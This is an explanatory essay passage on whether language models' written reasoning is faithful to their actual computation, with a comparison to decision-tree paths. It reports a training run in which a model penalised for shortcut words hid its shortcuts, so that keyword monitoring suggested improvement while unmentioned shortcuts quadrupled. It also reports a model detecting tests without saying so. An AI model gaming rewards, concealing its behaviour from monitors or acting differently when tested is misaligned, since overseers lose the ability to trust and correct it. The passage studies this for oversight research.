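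Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end:

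| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% figure is much larger because it counts words associated with shortcuts, and the model could drop many of those words while still mentioning what it did. Anyone monitoring the run by searching for those words would have thought the behaviour was improving a lot when it was getting worse.

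A model can score better under this kind of penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. In a second run, the part of the system that assigned the penalty had no access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This supports the view that the penalty caused the change in the first run. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. However, the result comes from one small run, and the penalised model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

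Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative about its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. Astra's depth is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a model's text can become less informative without a large increase in the number of steps the model can take between words.

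Tools that examine a model's internal activity can reveal some of what its written output leaves out. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into text, they found cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. They used other methods to confirm the cases they published.

### Written reasoning compared with a path through a tree

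A language model's written reasoning shows only part of the computation that produces its answer. Each word depends on thousands of operations that the reader can't see, and information can pass from one part of the text to another without appearing in it. A path through a decision tree also presents a series of steps that ends in an answer, but those steps are the whole computation, so nothing outside the path can influence the prediction.

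A path may include redundant tests, but a computer can remove them. Written reasoning may include sentences that had no effect on the answer and leave out facts that affected it. There is no complete list of tests to compare it with.

How closely a model's written reasoning matches the steps it actually takes depends on the task. If a calculation is too long for the model's layers to complete in one pass, the model needs the intermediate results it writes down, and changing one of them should change what follows. But the model can do a short calculation, such as 36 + 59, without writing out any steps, and then describe a plausible method that it did not use.

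Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives a past default as the reason. The loan officer can check whether the applicant has defaulted and whether the bank's rule treats this as enough for refusal. With the loan tree, the officer could also see from the other branch what would have happened without the default. The language model's text has no other branch, so the officer would have to remove the default from the application and run the model again.
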